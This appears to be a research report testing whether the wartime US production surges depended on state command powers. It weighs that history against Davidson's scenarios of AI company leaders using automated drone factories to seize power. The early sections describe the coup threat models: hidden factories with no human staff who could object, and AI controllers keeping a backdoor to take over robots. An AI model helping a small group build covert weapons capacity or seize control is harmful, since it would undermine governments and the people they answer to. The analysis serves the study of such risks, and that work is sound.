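# State command powers behind wartime production surges, and whether a small group could do without them

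## The argument and the production records behind it

During the two world wars, governments raised weapons output at speeds that industry rarely reaches in peacetime. American factories made 921 warplanes in 1939 and 96,318 in 1944, according to Smithsonian magazine's *300,000 Airplanes*. Output of tanks, ships and synthetic rubber also grew severalfold within a few years. In this report, a production surge is a rise in output of a complex good far above its earlier trend, sustained for a year or more. Governments paid for much of the wartime increase, but they also used command power, the legal authority to compel others, rather than pay them, to supply, work, lend, convert or hand over property. They rationed materials, directed workers, stopped civilian production and took over plants.

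These episodes now serve as evidence in a debate about artificial intelligence and concentrated power. Some researchers worry that the leaders of an AI company could use its technology to arm themselves and overthrow a government. One reply is that the wartime growth rates depended on powers that only a state has, so a small group could not match them until it had won. Here "small group" means people who do not control the state, such as those leaders and their allies, and "incumbent state" means the government they would have to overcome.

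### Self-built hard power

The scenario this reply addresses comes from Tom Davidson, who studies seizures of power at Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford. In an April 2025 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Davidson used the term "self-built hard power" for a private group that creates its own armed force and industrial base and uses them to overthrow the government. He distinguished it from a military coup, in which plotters subvert the existing army, and from the slower process in which an elected leader removes the checks on his own office. The distinction matters for production because coup plotters use weapons the state has already bought, while a group that builds its own hard power has to make them.

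Davidson described two versions. In the quick and secret one, AI systems begin to improve AI, and within a couple of years a company that had nothing useful for weapons research has hundreds of millions of AI workers at the level of human experts. The company moves into robotics, and its few factories, which outsiders believe make industrial robots, produce large numbers of tiny military drones. No humans work there, so nobody inside can object or tell the authorities. The drone force takes symbolic targets, threatens the units that might resist and declares a victory that nobody contests, without having to destroy the national army.

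In the other version, the company expands openly and over a long period. It invests in materials science, construction, energy, electronics and robotics, and rebuilds much of the country's industry around its own technology. Most people welcome this because it makes the economy grow. The military may be slow to adopt the new technology, perhaps out of fear of coups. Eventually the company controls so much industry that it could switch to weapons within a few months, and Davidson thinks that threatening to switch might be enough. The owner could be a single visible firm, a network of subsidiaries, or even a set of independent companies that all depend on the same AI, where the AI's controllers have left themselves a way to take over the robots.

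Davidson wrote up the idea with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which also explains why private armies do not do this today. Building a serious military force takes many people a long time, and a government would notice and stop the attempt well before it became dangerous. Automated design and manufacture would remove the need for those people and shorten the time. In the report's example, which combines the two versions, a company builds a huge industrial base in the open, the government tries to break it up as a monopoly, and the chief executive orders the robot workforce to make an army of small drones.

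In August 2025, Davidson acknowledged on the AI risk podcast AXRP, in the episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, that there is very little precedent for any of this. His nearest examples were rich American companies in very poor countries, such as the fruit company that arranged a military coup to protect its business. He knew of no arms manufacturer that had turned its own products on its government. Weapons have so far needed soldiers, who are trained by the state and committed to the law, and a country usually buys from several suppliers, who would all have to collude. Autonomous weapons and a very concentrated AI industry could weaken both obstacles. Davidson also granted that the scenario of a coup from a handful of automated factories relies heavily on the more extreme claims about what superintelligent AI could achieve.

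### The five premises

The reply from war production accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that a company might want to do this and might have very capable AI. Its objection concerns the speed and scale of manufacturing. Set out in full, it has five premises:

1. The wartime surges depended on command powers.
2. Only the holder of the state has these powers.
3. A small group lacks them until it has won.
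4. AI cannot replace them.
5. A successful seizure of power needs production on the scale of a surge.

If all five hold, a small group cannot arm itself in time. Any one of them could be false even if the others are true, and testing them requires quite different kinds of evidence.

Whether the surges depended on command powers is a question for economic historians. Governments in both wars also placed enormous orders and paid for factories, and if the orders and money mainly caused the surges, a sufficiently rich company could do much the same. Whether only the holder of the state has command powers is partly a legal question, since a government can lend some of its authority to a private firm. Whether a small group must go without them until it wins depends on politics. Davidson discussed with 80,000 Hours an alliance between a company and a president who chooses not to enforce the laws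 against private weapons. A group with such an ally would benefit from some of the state's powers before taking control of the state.

The premise about AI is a forecast, and it may hold for some powers and fail for others. A government directs workers because workers are scarce, and a company with enough capable robots would need that power less. Robots would still need aluminium and rubber to build with, though better engineering might reduce how much a design requires. Davidson guesses that perhaps as few as 10,000 drones would be enough. If he is anywhere near right, the history of wartime production is much less relevant to the question.

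Refuting the argument would not show that the scenario is likely. A private build-up could still fail for lack of time, skill or secrecy, and the state would keep its command powers and could use them against the group.

The quick version, a secret build-up, works only if a fairly small arsenal is enough, because a hidden factory cannot easily take in materials on the scale of a war economy without somebody noticing. The open version is less constrained, since its long period of growth runs on ordinary commercial demand and need not be especially fast by wartime standards. Only the final switch to weapons resembles a mobilisation, and the company already owns the plants, so unlike a wartime ministry it needs no legal power to convert them. It would still lack authority over everyone else, including the suppliers of its materials and components and any human workers it still employs.

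### The four powers

"Command powers" covers several things that governments did under different laws and often through different agencies. They fall into four groups.

- Materials: officials give important orders a priority rating, which obliges the supplier to fill them before unrated or lower-rated orders, and they make allocations, which divide a scarce material among its users in fixed quantities.
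- Labour: the state tells people where to work, forbids them to leave, or conscripts or forces them into war industries.
- Finance: the state commits public money, which it raises through taxes and borrowing, to guaranteed orders and to new factories, including government-owned, contractor-operated plants, which it pays for and a private firm runs.
- Plants: the state restricts or bans civilian goods through limitation orders, makes owners convert their factories, and requisitions property, meaning that it takes the use or ownership by compulsion, usually with compensation.

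Finance fits the definition of command power least well. Taxes are compulsory, but a manufacturer who accepts a guaranteed order does so for the money. Finance is also the power that a very rich company could most easily imitate, and the company in Forethought's illustration raises trillions of dollars. The more of the wartime growth came from finance rather than from the three more coercive powers, the more this weakens the argument.

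### How fast output grew

In April 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, published *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026). Denain and Rivière studied how quickly factories could make robots if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. They looked for complex physical goods whose makers had faced a sudden jump in demand, and compared each good's annual production multiplier before and after the jump. The multiplier is one year's output divided by the previous year's, so a value of 2.8 means that output grew 2.8-fold.

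A multiplier converts easily into a doubling time, which is often simpler to picture. If output grows by a factor m every 12 months, then after t months it has grown by a factor m^(t/12). Setting this equal to 2 and taking logarithms gives

t = 12 × ln 2 / ln m months.

For m = 2.8, the doubling time is 12 × 0.693 / 1.030, or about 8 months. The table gives the multipliers from Denain and Rivière and the doubling times calculated from them. FPV (first-person view) drones are small, cheap aircraft that a pilot steers through an onboard camera, and many carry an explosive.

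| Case | Multiplier before | Multiplier after | Doubling time before | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 37 months | 8 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 9 months | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 30 months | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | no growth | 5 months |
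| FPV drones, worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 80 months | 30 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 | 1.7 | no growth | 16 months |

Denain and Rivière divide the later annual growth multiplier by the earlier one and conclude that demand shocks sped up growth by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2 in the most comparable cases. The ratio is 2.2 for fighters, about 1.7 for American tanks and shells, and 1.4 for Soviet tanks. Synthetic rubber, at 4.65, is far above this range, and FPV drones, at 1.2, are somewhat below it. The ratio understates the change because multipliers compound. Over three years, fighter output would have almost doubled at 1.25 a year, but grown 22-fold at 2.8.

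The drone row's multiplier of 1.32 is hard to reconcile with Denain and Rivière's report that FPV production began in artisan workshops and reached more than 2 million a year. The multiplier is close to the growth rate they give for drones of every kind, so the row may well cover the whole market, in which case it understates the growth in military drones.

### Small beginnings

High multipliers are easiest to reach when output starts near zero. An industry that goes from 100 units to 465 has the same multiplier as one that goes from 100,000 to 465,000, but the first may need only another workshop, while the second needs many factories, workers and suppliers. Denain and Rivière think the current growth of humanoid robots is probably anomalous, partly for this reason. The point also applies to their historical cases. Synthetic rubber has the highest multiplier in the table, and it began as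 almost no industry. It still took four years to build, even with huge sums of government capital and the urgency of war.

The growth rate for American aircraft production depends heavily on the starting figure. Smithsonian magazine puts 1939 production at 921 warplanes. The rise to 96,318 in 1944 is then 105-fold, with an average annual multiplier of 2.5 and a doubling time of 9 months. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission puts the 1939 figure at fewer than 6,000 planes, probably because it includes civilian aircraft. Starting from 6,000, the rise is 16-fold, with an average annual multiplier of 1.7 and a doubling time of 15 months.

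For the argument about command powers, the absolute quantities matter more than the multiplier. Building a few hundred aircraft takes little aluminium from other users, and the manufacturer can buy what it needs. At the end of 1943 the United States had 81 plants making airframes, engines and propellers, and the industry occupied 175 million square feet of floor space. An industry of that size competes with the rest of the economy for metal, machine tools and people, so a power to decide who goes without becomes valuable. A small group would reach that point early if it needed a war economy's output, but if it needed only a modest arsenal, it might expand production very fast without ever reaching it.

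### What the table can and cannot settle

The figures appear to support the first premise, but six cases are too few to separate the effect of command powers from the effects of order size, urgency, product and starting point. All four cases from the Second World War, when governments used command powers widely, have higher multipliers after the shock than either case from the war in Ukraine. But American tank output was already growing 2.57-fold a year before the shock, faster than output of Soviet tanks or artillery shells grew after their shocks.

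Denain and Rivière note that wartime cases are unusual because governments could use their authority to redirect entire industries, as when car factories switched to military vehicles. A robot boom might lack such help, but the demand for machines that could do most manual work might be far larger than any demand in the table, and would draw in more capital. They leave open whether the historical rates are too optimistic or too pessimistic a guide. They also assume that ordinary human engineers, managers and workers run the expansion, and mostly set aside robots that help build more robots. Their rates therefore cannot be used to test the premise that AI cannot replace command powers.

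American aircraft production peaked at more than 9,000 planes in March 1944. The Commission reports that by that spring factories were building more planes than the forces could use, so production began to fall. Growth slowed because the need had been met, and the slowdown is therefore weak evidence of how many more planes the factories could have built.

Dates are a better test of the first premise than comparisons between countries or products. According to the Commission, American aircraft output doubled in 1940 and again in 1941, and the United States entered the war only in December 1941. Much of the growth therefore came before the country was fighting. How strongly that growth supports the argument depends on which powers the government was already using, and on whose orders.

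## Priority ratings and the allocation of materials

For much of the aircraft expansion of 1940 and 1941, the American government could already put military orders ahead of civilian ones. Congress gave the president this authority on 28 June 1940, and officials used it in increasingly elaborate ways, beginning with priority ratings, which ranked orders without fixing quantities. When the ratings broke down in 1942, officials tried to set the purchases of each large war plant from Washington. From 1943 they rationed steel, copper and aluminium under the Controlled Materials Plan.

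Monthly output figures give good reason to doubt the many histories that treat the Plan as the reform that made the production surge possible. If those histories are right, they strongly support the premise that the surges depended on command powers, because no private buyer could have run such a scheme. The figures are less informative about the ratings that came before the Plan.

### The legal basis

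The law took its main wartime form in the Second War Powers Act, which the U.S. Congress (1942) passed in March of that year. The president could give priority to any order he considered necessary for national defence, including subcontracts and orders for allied governments. He could require a firm to accept such an order and fill it before its other orders. If defence needs would cause a shortage of materials or industrial facilities, he could allocate them on whatever conditions he thought necessary. Officials could inspect a company's books and premises, and anyone who wilfully disobeyed risked a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both.

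Another clause protected suppliers that broke contracts with civilian customers to obey an official instruction. They owed those customers no damages, even if a court later found the instruction invalid. A rich private buyer could imitate part of this by paying well above the market price and covering the supplier's damages, but it could not make an unwilling supplier accept the order, and it could not inspect the stocks of other firms that wanted the same metal.

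The president delegated these powers to the War Production Board, a civilian agency he had created in January 1942, according to the Board's *War Production in 1944* (1945). The Board in turn let the armed services assign many of the ratings. The U.S. Congress repeated the penalties in the Defense Production Act of 1950, the basis of present law.

### How a rating travelled

Ratings started with the finished weapon and moved down the supply chain. Suppose the Army gave an order for tanks a rating of A-1. The tank maker extended that rating to its order for engines, the engine maker extended it to its order with a foundry, and so on down to the mill that supplied the metal. The Office of Production Management's *Report on Allocations and Priorities of War Materials* (1942) describes the paperwork as it stood in December 1941, shortly before the Board took over. The contractor usually filled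 in the extension form, and an Army or Navy field officer countersigned it to certify that the contractor was asking for no more material than the order required.

The first priority ratings used three letters, A, B and C, each with ten numbered levels. Military items, merchant ships and cutting tools were rated A-1. Locomotives, freight cars and mining machinery were rated from A-2 to A-5, and farm machinery and health supplies from A-6 to A-10. A firm without a military contract could apply for a rating on a single purchase, and officials handled several thousand of these applications every day. To reduce the load, they gave some industries a blanket rating and let factories automatically use A-10 for repair materials.

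Priority ratings were useful when two important programmes needed the same thing. In a hypothetical example from the August 1943 issue of the U.S. Naval Institute's *Proceedings*, a manufacturer's valves are needed for both escort ships and synthetic rubber plants. Even if both programmes have accurate schedules, the manufacturer cannot meet them both, so the ratings determine which customer waits.

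### Priorities inflation

Priority ratings can determine which of two orders is filled first only if the ratings differ, and increasingly they were the same. *The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996) traces the problem to the incentives of the people who assigned the ratings. An official who gave every contract an A-1 could not be blamed if one came in late. Prime contractors, who could put ratings on their subcontracts, had the same reason to choose the highest. This hurt other buyers, whose own ratings now counted for less.

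A rating also did not guarantee any amount of material, and an A-1 rating came to mean little more than permission to look for it. If a mill had 100 tons of copper and A-1 orders for 150 tons, the ratings put those orders ahead of the A-2 orders but did not determine which A-1 customers would go short.

The upper priority ratings were already crowded before the United States entered the war. The Office of Production Management reported that orders rated A-1 to A-10 took 97.5 percent of the copper available for allocation in November 1941. At that rate they would take 1,708,000 of the 1,752,000 short tons expected in 1942, leaving 44,000 for everyone else. The country had used about a million tons in 1940. The A ratings also covered machine tools and some goods for civilian health, so not all of this copper went into weapons. But buyers could expect almost no copper without an A rating, and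 even with one they had to compete with nearly every other user.

Officials responded by adding levels at the top. In November 1941 they divided A-1 into ten grades, from A-1-a to A-1-j, and later they created AA and AAA ratings above it. The new grades soon came under the same pressure. The general rating of the Manhattan District, the Army organisation that built the atomic bomb, rose from AA-3 in July 1942 to AA-2X in March 1943 and AA-1 in July 1944. The District's history presents these increases as a way to keep up with the inflation of everyone else's ratings (Manhattan District, 1947).

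Officials had kept the project's general rating at the same level as other war construction to avoid attracting attention. From September 1942 the project could also issue AAA ratings for individual orders that could not otherwise be filled in time. Even with these ratings and the president's personal backing, the Manhattan District needed hundreds of special directives from the Board to hold or improve its place in suppliers' schedules.

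### More orders than the economy could fill

The deeper problem was that total orders exceeded what the economy could produce. In January 1942 the Board totalled the year's military production programmes at about $60 billion, but estimated that the economy could produce only about $40 billion. *Full Tide of War*, part of the Bureau of the Budget's official history of the war administration, gives these figures. Factories eventually beat the estimate by 10 percent but still fell far short of the programmes. During the summer and autumn, scores of production lines, possibly hundreds, stopped briefly because they had run out of materials. Meanwhile, some shipyards held steel that they could not use for 18 months, although the Navy urgently needed escort ships.

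Much of the remedy was to order less. The Army cut its supply programme for 1942 from $62 billion in February to $31 billion in November, roughly what industry delivered that year. The government needed no power over suppliers to reduce its own purchases. The excess had come from several military services with enormous budgets and separate deadlines, all trying to buy the same metal. Some of the official control over materials therefore addressed a problem the state had created. A single company would be less likely to have its own orders conflict in this way, but it would still have to compete with every other buyer and could get ahead of them only by paying more.

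### The Production Requirements Plan

The Board's first replacement for the ratings was the Production Requirements Plan. Each manufacturer reported its stocks and recent use of scarce materials, its rated orders and its planned output for the next quarter. The Board then decided how much of each material the manufacturer could buy and which ratings it could use. Prime contractors could no longer issue their own ratings for raw materials, which removed one cause of inflation, and officials could use the reports to add up national demand.

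Officials tried the scheme on a voluntary basis from December 1941 and made it compulsory for about 10,000 of the larger war contractors in October 1942, when it was already failing. According to David Novick, Melvin Anshen and William Truppner, whose account Landon-Lane and Rockoff follow, the Board had too few staff and too little time to organise them, and some of its own officials opposed the scheme. Large industrialists and the Army's supply command also attacked it as unworkable. Officials did find large excess stocks through the reports, but a central office had to make separate decisions about thousands of plants and a long list of materials, and it could not do this quickly enough.

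### How the Controlled Materials Plan worked

Ferdinand Eberstadt, an investment banker who had joined the Board, produced a simpler scheme, which the Board announced on 2 November 1942. It covered only steel, copper and aluminium. Almost every weapon contained at least one of these, so by limiting the metals the Board hoped to limit demand for labour and everything else as well. The Controlled Materials Plan began on a trial basis in April 1943 and became compulsory in July. It worked in five steps:

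1. Manufacturers drew up bills of materials. These listed the metal needed for one unit of a product, including the metal that would become scrap, and how long before delivery the maker would need it. Subcontractors sent this information to prime contractors, who sent the totals to the agency that was buying the product.
2. Each buying agency, known as a claimant agency, told the Board how much metal its programmes would need. There were seven at first, among them the War Department, the Navy Department and the Maritime Commission, which bought merchant ships.
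3. The Board's Requirements Committee compared the requests with the expected supply and gave each agency an allotment. An agency that received less than it had asked for had to shrink its programmes to fit.
4. The agency divided its allotment among its prime contractors, who kept what they needed and passed on the rest to their subcontractors. Every share had an allotment number, in effect a ration ticket, which identified the programme and the month.
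5. The firm that needed the metal put the number on its order. The mill honoured it and reported its shipments to the Board.

Cheating was a crime, and the Second War Powers Act set the penalties. The Board allotted materials directly to manufacturers whose products went to many kinds of customers, because tracing each item to a final weapon would have been impractical.

Once an order had an allotment, its rating no longer mattered for these metals. The military historian Gropman (1996), in *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II*, considers this the revolutionary part of the Plan. Under the ratings, officials had approved claims for far more metal than was available and then tried to rank them. Under the Plan, they kept total claims close to the supply, so they had much less need to rank them.

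The War Production Board's *Controlled Materials Plan* (1942), a set of instructions for industry, kept the old system of priority ratings for all materials it did not control and for components such as valves and motors. A manufacturer with more top-rated orders for components than it could fill had to take them in order of arrival. *Full Tide of War* points out that the Navy might therefore receive electrical equipment for ships a year away from launch while the Army waited for something urgent. The Board was already scheduling the production and distribution of a few scarce components, such as machine tools and compressors, and in February 1943 it extended this control to more components.

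Landon-Lane and Rockoff describe the Plan as a retreat from earlier attempts to control production in detail, despite its reputation as central planning. The Board decided how much metal each agency would get but left most other decisions to agencies and contractors. Metal was still divided very unequally between military and civilian users. According to the War Production Board, the four military agencies received about 55 percent of the carbon steel and 78 percent of the aluminium in 1944, while the office representing civilian consumers received less than 1.5 percent of the carbon steel.

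Part of the design came from Britain. In September 1942 a committee of the Board returned from England and recommended the British system of steel allocation, and Eberstadt had British advisers flown over while he worked out the details. But Britain centralised munitions purchasing under civilian officials, whereas the American armed services bought their own, as Gropman notes. The Board therefore had to divide metal among military buyers whose contracts it did not control.

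### One quarter's steel

The carbon steel figures for the fourth quarter of 1943, from the table in Landon-Lane and Rockoff, show how the Plan worked in practice. The percentages are calculated from the tonnages.

| Stage | Million short tons | Percentage of estimated supply |
|---|---|---|
| Requested by claimant agencies | 19.599 | 127.5 |
| Estimated supply | 15.376 | 100.0 |
| Allotted to claimant agencies | 16.699 | 108.6 |
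| Issued to prime consumers | 15.890 | 103.3 |

The agencies asked for 27.5 percent more steel than the mills were likely to make. Some of this was real demand, but agencies expected a cut and had reason to ask for more than they needed. The Board reduced the requests by 2.9 million tons, or about 15 percent. It still allotted 8.6 percent more than the estimated supply, possibly to keep the mills under pressure. The paper's text, however, gives the allotment as 16.898 million tons, which would make the excess 9.9 percent.

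The agencies then issued their prime consumers, mostly large defence contractors, permission to buy only 15.890 million tons of steel. They left about 0.8 million tons, almost 5 percent of the allotment, unissued. Landon-Lane and Rockoff argue that this would be odd during a severe shortage, when permission to buy steel is valuable. Agencies might have kept some of their allotment as an emergency reserve, which would be consistent with scarcity. They might also have overstated their needs, cut their programmes or found metal elsewhere, and in those cases the shortage was smaller than the requests implied.

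The evidence is stronger for aluminium than for carbon steel. In the same quarter, agencies issued tickets for only 87.6 percent of the estimated aluminium supply, so some metal was not covered by a ticket. Tickets for carbon steel still exceeded the supply by 3.3 percent. Output figures also suggest that the worst shortages were over. Copper production peaked in June 1943, just before the Plan became compulsory. Aluminium production peaked in October 1943 and steel production in March 1944. Production then fell because orders declined, although the mills could have made more.

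### Did the Plan raise output?

The case for the Plan rests largely on annual figures. In his 1951 history of the mobilisation, the journalist Eliot Janeway noted that munitions output rose from just over $30 billion in 1942 to almost $60 billion in 1943, and credited the Plan. But annual totals cannot show whether output rose before or after the Plan took effect.

Most of the growth that Janeway attributed to the Plan happened without it. Landon-Lane and Rockoff used the Board's monthly index of munitions production, which weights the physical quantities of different weapons by fixed prices. The index was already at 86 percent of its wartime maximum when the Plan became compulsory in July 1943. A separate series by the economist Simon Kuznets, which adjusts for inefficiency in the new war industries, rose by only 2.3 percent between the second and fourth quarters of 1943.

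They also looked for structural breaks, months when the trend of a series changes. Their test compares the average monthly change in output before and after each possible month and picks the month where the difference is clearest. Because this method finds only one break at a time, they applied it to two overlapping periods and then checked the results with a method that allows several breaks.

For total munitions, both methods found breaks in January 1942 and December 1943. The index rose by 0.65 points a month before the first break and 4.35 points a month after it, then fell by 0.77 points a month after the second. They found no break in April or July 1943. Ammunition was the only category whose growth sped up between the January 1942 and December 1943 breaks, and it did so in February 1943, before the trial of the Plan. Growth in gun production had slowed in January 1943.

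A regression of the monthly percentage growth of munitions output, from January 1942 until the peak, on the previous month's number of unemployed workers and whether the Plan was in force gave a less decisive result. Output grew faster when more workers were unemployed. Growth was 1.16 percentage points a month higher with the Plan in force, but this estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero, with a 95 percent confidence interval, calculated from the published figures, of about −4 to +7 points. The regression could not rule out a substantial effect because there were too few months between the start of the Plan and the peak, so the timing of the growth is better evidence.

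The Plan might also have helped factories make more from the same labour and metal. In the Maritime Commission's shipyards, output per hour of work rose by about 12 percent between July 1943 and the production peak, which Landon-Lane and Rockoff treat as the most the Plan could have contributed. They think the real contribution was much smaller, because yards were learning to build the same ships faster through long production runs. In the aircraft industry, the Plan was not fully in force at first. The office that distributed aluminium shapes overstated its needs and, in effect, kept two sets of books for about two quarters. The figures did not match until two months before aircraft output peaked.

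### What the timing leaves open

Most historians have sided with Janeway. R. Elberton Smith, in the Army's official history, compared the launch of the Plan to D-Day, and *Full Tide of War* calls Eberstadt's reforms epochal. Gropman is more restrained. He thinks the Plan controlled what factories built and when they built it well, but that it took a great deal of time and many thousands of staff. Rockoff himself had accepted the favourable view in a 1984 book.

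Alan Milward's version is the hardest to refute with production totals. He argued that without the Plan there would not have been enough steel for landing craft. Moving steel from a less urgent ship to a landing craft could matter greatly to an invasion but barely change the total index. Landon-Lane and Rockoff tested ships and six other categories separately, but these categories are too broad to show such a shift.

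They also considered whether manufacturers had responded early, after the announcement in November 1942. This seems unlikely, because the Board had little credibility by then and a firm that expected rationing had good reason to hoard. The Plan may also have prevented output from collapsing in late 1943. They reply that a working factory with trained staff and secure supplies can normally continue as long as it has orders. This is reasonable where supplies are secure, but the stoppages of 1942 show that they had not always been.

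The tests cover only the Controlled Materials Plan. Priority ratings had existed since 1940, and by the end of 1941 officials were also allocating copper and several other materials directly, so a study of 1943 cannot measure the effect of these earlier controls. Their effect cannot be isolated from the acceleration in January 1942 either, because it followed Pearl Harbor and coincided with a surge in new military orders. Landon-Lane and Rockoff prefer to explain the expansion by the profits available, and compare it to a gold rush.

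Munitions output rose quickly throughout 1942, even though the ratings were at their most disorderly that year. Fast growth evidently did not require a well-run system for ranking military orders against each other. It may still have required a way to keep metal from civilian users, and even inflated ratings did that. Officials could not use them to decide whether a tank or a ship should get the next ton of copper, but a refrigerator maker with no rating was unlikely to get it.

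## Guaranteed orders and publicly financed factories

A priority rating could help a manufacturer obtain metal, but somebody still had to pay for the factory. In the summer of 1940, seven weeks after Congress had appropriated $400 million for 4,000 planes, the War Department had signed contracts for only 33. Many people thought the aircraft industry had gone on strike against the government, according to *Expansion of Aircraft Production*, a chapter of the official history of the Army Air Forces. The dispute was largely about who would lose money if the emergency ended early.

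### Why high prices were not enough

A firm may have to build a factory that lasts for decades to fill a weapons contract that lasts a year or two. Suppose a firm builds an engine plant for $10 million, and the government agrees to pay an extra $1,000 for each of 10,000 engines to cover the cost. If the war ends after 3,000 engines, the firm has recovered $3 million and owns a plant it may not need. A higher price would increase the firm's profit in a long war, but the firm would still lose money if the orders stopped early enough.

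After the First World War, the military abruptly cancelled many contracts, and firms that had expanded to fill them lost heavily, as Bossie and Mason (2020) recount in *The Public Role in Economic Transformation*. In 1940 the United States was still at peace, and nobody knew how long the demand for weapons would last. Eugene Grace, the head of Bethlehem Steel, accepted that the country needed more steel plants but did not think the company should spend its stockholders' money on plants with no commercial value. American Affairs' *When the Government Owned Factories* describes his view as typical of the older heavy industries.

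Large banks had big idle reserves and were willing to finance production for existing orders. Jacoby and Saulnier (1942), in *Term Lending in Defense and War*, examined a group of banks that held $460 million of defence loans in April 1941. Only $96 million of this was in loans of a year or more, and about $35 million of that was solely for new plant. It is unclear from these figures whether the banks or the manufacturers were more reluctant, but little private credit was going into war factories.

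On 28 June 1940 Congress lowered the maximum profit on aircraft contracts from 12 to 8 percent, and manufacturers promptly refused to sign. In October it replaced the fixed limit with a tax on excess profits. Part of the summer's delay therefore came from a rule that no private buyer would have had to follow.

### Faster tax write-offs

The government introduced its three main remedies between August and October 1940. The mildest was accelerated depreciation. Normally a firm could deduct 5 percent of the cost of a building and 10 percent of the cost of equipment from its taxable income each year. For a certified defence plant, it could now deduct at least 20 percent of both and write off the whole cost within five years.

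Older tax rules did not cover the risk that worried manufacturers. A firm could claim an extra deduction for a plant that had become obsolete but not for one that had merely lost its market, according to an official study, *Policies Governing Private Financing of Emergency Facilities* (Allen 1944). It could also deduct the loss on a plant it abandoned, but only in the year it did so, when it might have little profit to deduct the loss from. Under the new law, it could take the deductions while its war profits were high.

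The tax savings covered only part of a possible loss. If the tax rate were 40 percent, a firm that deducted the full cost of a $10 million plant would save $4 million. It would have to recover the other $6 million by using or selling the plant.

Firms used the faster write-offs for about $6.5 billion of facilities, roughly a quarter of wartime manufacturing investment. Bossie and Mason think the effect on war production was much smaller than that total suggests, because firms mostly chose safe projects with a clear peacetime use and would probably have built them anyway. The War Department's certificates averaged less than $300,000 each, far too little for a large new aircraft plant, which fits this interpretation.

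### Repayment over 60 months

The National Defense Advisory Commission, a civilian body that helped organise rearmament, wanted to use private capital but saw that firms needed more protection. In August 1940 it announced the Emergency Plant Facilities contract. The manufacturer borrowed from a bank to build the plant, and the government repaid the full cost directly to the bank in 60 equal monthly payments. After the last payment, the government took ownership unless the manufacturer chose to buy the plant at cost minus depreciation or at a negotiated price.

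On paper, this removed most of the risk, but the payments began only when the manufacturer had finished the plant and obtained a government certificate. Until then, neither the manufacturer nor the bank could be certain of getting its money back. The government also had to have enough cash available to repay the whole loan, so it was paying interest on money it did not need to borrow.

Officials approved only $342 million of facilities under these contracts, according to White's *Financing Industrial Expansion for War* (1949). That is less than 1.5 percent of wartime investment in industrial facilities. Officials still kept the scheme's rule in later arrangements that the price of a weapon should not include the cost of the factory.

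### The Wright engine plant

The most successful remedy came out of a failed negotiation with Wright Aeronautical, one of the two dominant aircraft engine makers. In June 1940 the Advisory Commission asked the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a government lender created during the Depression, to finance a Wright plant near Cincinnati that was planned to make more than 12,000 engines a year.

The first proposal was a loan at 3 percent interest for the entire cost of the plant, plus $22 million of interest-free working capital. Wright would repay the principal of the plant loan only from the price of its engines, at $800 an engine, so repayments would stop if the orders stopped. At 12,000 engines a year, Wright would repay $9.6 million a year, and it would own the plant once the loan was repaid.

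Clifford Durr, the lender's general counsel, thought the terms absurdly generous, because Wright would pledge none of its own credit and would get a factory the government had paid for. Wright turned them down, partly because of the new profit limit and partly because it feared owning a plant without orders. The $800 would have inflated its apparent profit on each engine. Bossie and Mason write that the loan would have put Wright in great financial difficulty if the orders had failed to arrive, which is hard to reconcile with Durr's view that the company was risking nothing. Wright may have been worried about interest and upkeep, which it would have owed even if the plant sat idle.

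Durr proposed that the government own the plant. A new subsidiary, the Defense Plant Corporation, would pay for it and lease it to Wright for one dollar a year. The engine price would no longer include a charge for the factory, so Wright would neither breach the profit limit nor receive a free plant. Wright would earn less if the engines cost too much to make. If the war ended early, the government would be left with an unwanted factory, and Wright would have no plant loan to repay.

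A nominal rent also avoided a pointless exchange of money. White records that the Corporation's first lease, in September 1940, went to the car maker Packard, which was to build 800 Rolls-Royce aircraft engines a month. The Corporation bought $8 million of machinery and Britain contributed $16 million. The rent was $1,500 for each engine delivered to the American government, which was to receive one engine in three. At full output, the rent would have repaid the Corporation's $8 million in 20 months. But Packard could add the rent to its price, so one part of the government would have been paying another through Packard.

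### The Defense Plant Corporation at work

The Corporation seldom chose its own projects. A sponsor, usually the War Department or later the War Production Board, asked for a plant, and the staff tried to act within 24 hours. Henderson's *Construction Activities of the Reconstruction Finance Corporation* reports that in about 70 percent of cases the sponsor immediately reimbursed a fixed share of the cost and promised the rest if Congress later provided the money. The military could therefore start more plants than its own budget would have allowed. American Affairs puts the gain at up to two and a half times.

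By the end of 1945 the Corporation had authorised almost $9 billion of projects. It financed and owned about a third of the plant and equipment that the country built during the war. Its speed weakened its control over spending. Auditors later complained of an excessive disregard for cost and could not determine exactly how much it had invested in each plant.

Public money also did not guarantee a quick agreement when there was only one established supplier. Alcoa had been the country's only producer of raw aluminium when the Corporation's staff negotiated with a new entrant, Reynolds Metals, in 1941. Jesse Jones, who headed the parent lender, stopped the deal and bargained personally with Alcoa. He offered to let it build all 600 million pounds of the planned capacity, keep 15 percent of the profits from the government's plants and receive compensation for any losses. The dispute that followed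 took months, and less than 10 percent of the new capacity was ready by Pearl Harbor. According to American Affairs, Jones's delays did nearly as much damage as Alcoa's behaviour. A private buyer might have negotiated more competently, but it would have faced the same monopoly.

Even after an agreement, factories took a long time to build. A new aircraft assembly plant needed an average of 31 months to reach full production, including 18 months before it made its first acceptable plane. When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, none of the new combat aircraft plants authorised since June 1940 had produced an aircraft, so they were not the reason output doubled in 1940 and again in 1941. By 1944, the new assembly plants had made more than 35 percent of all the airframe weight produced since 1940. *Expansion of Aircraft Production* records that twelve older plants, greatly enlarged, had made more than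 half.

### Wages, materials and machine tools

Contractors also needed money to run the factories, and few could predict what an unfamiliar weapon would cost. Procurement officers therefore negotiated cost-plus-a-fixed-fee contracts, which Garin and Rothbaum (2024) describe in *The Long-Run Impacts of Public Industrial Investment on Local Development*. The government paid the contractor's costs plus a fee agreed in advance. If the two sides expected a job to cost $20 million and set the fee at $1 million, the contractor earned $1 million even if the cost rose to $30 million.

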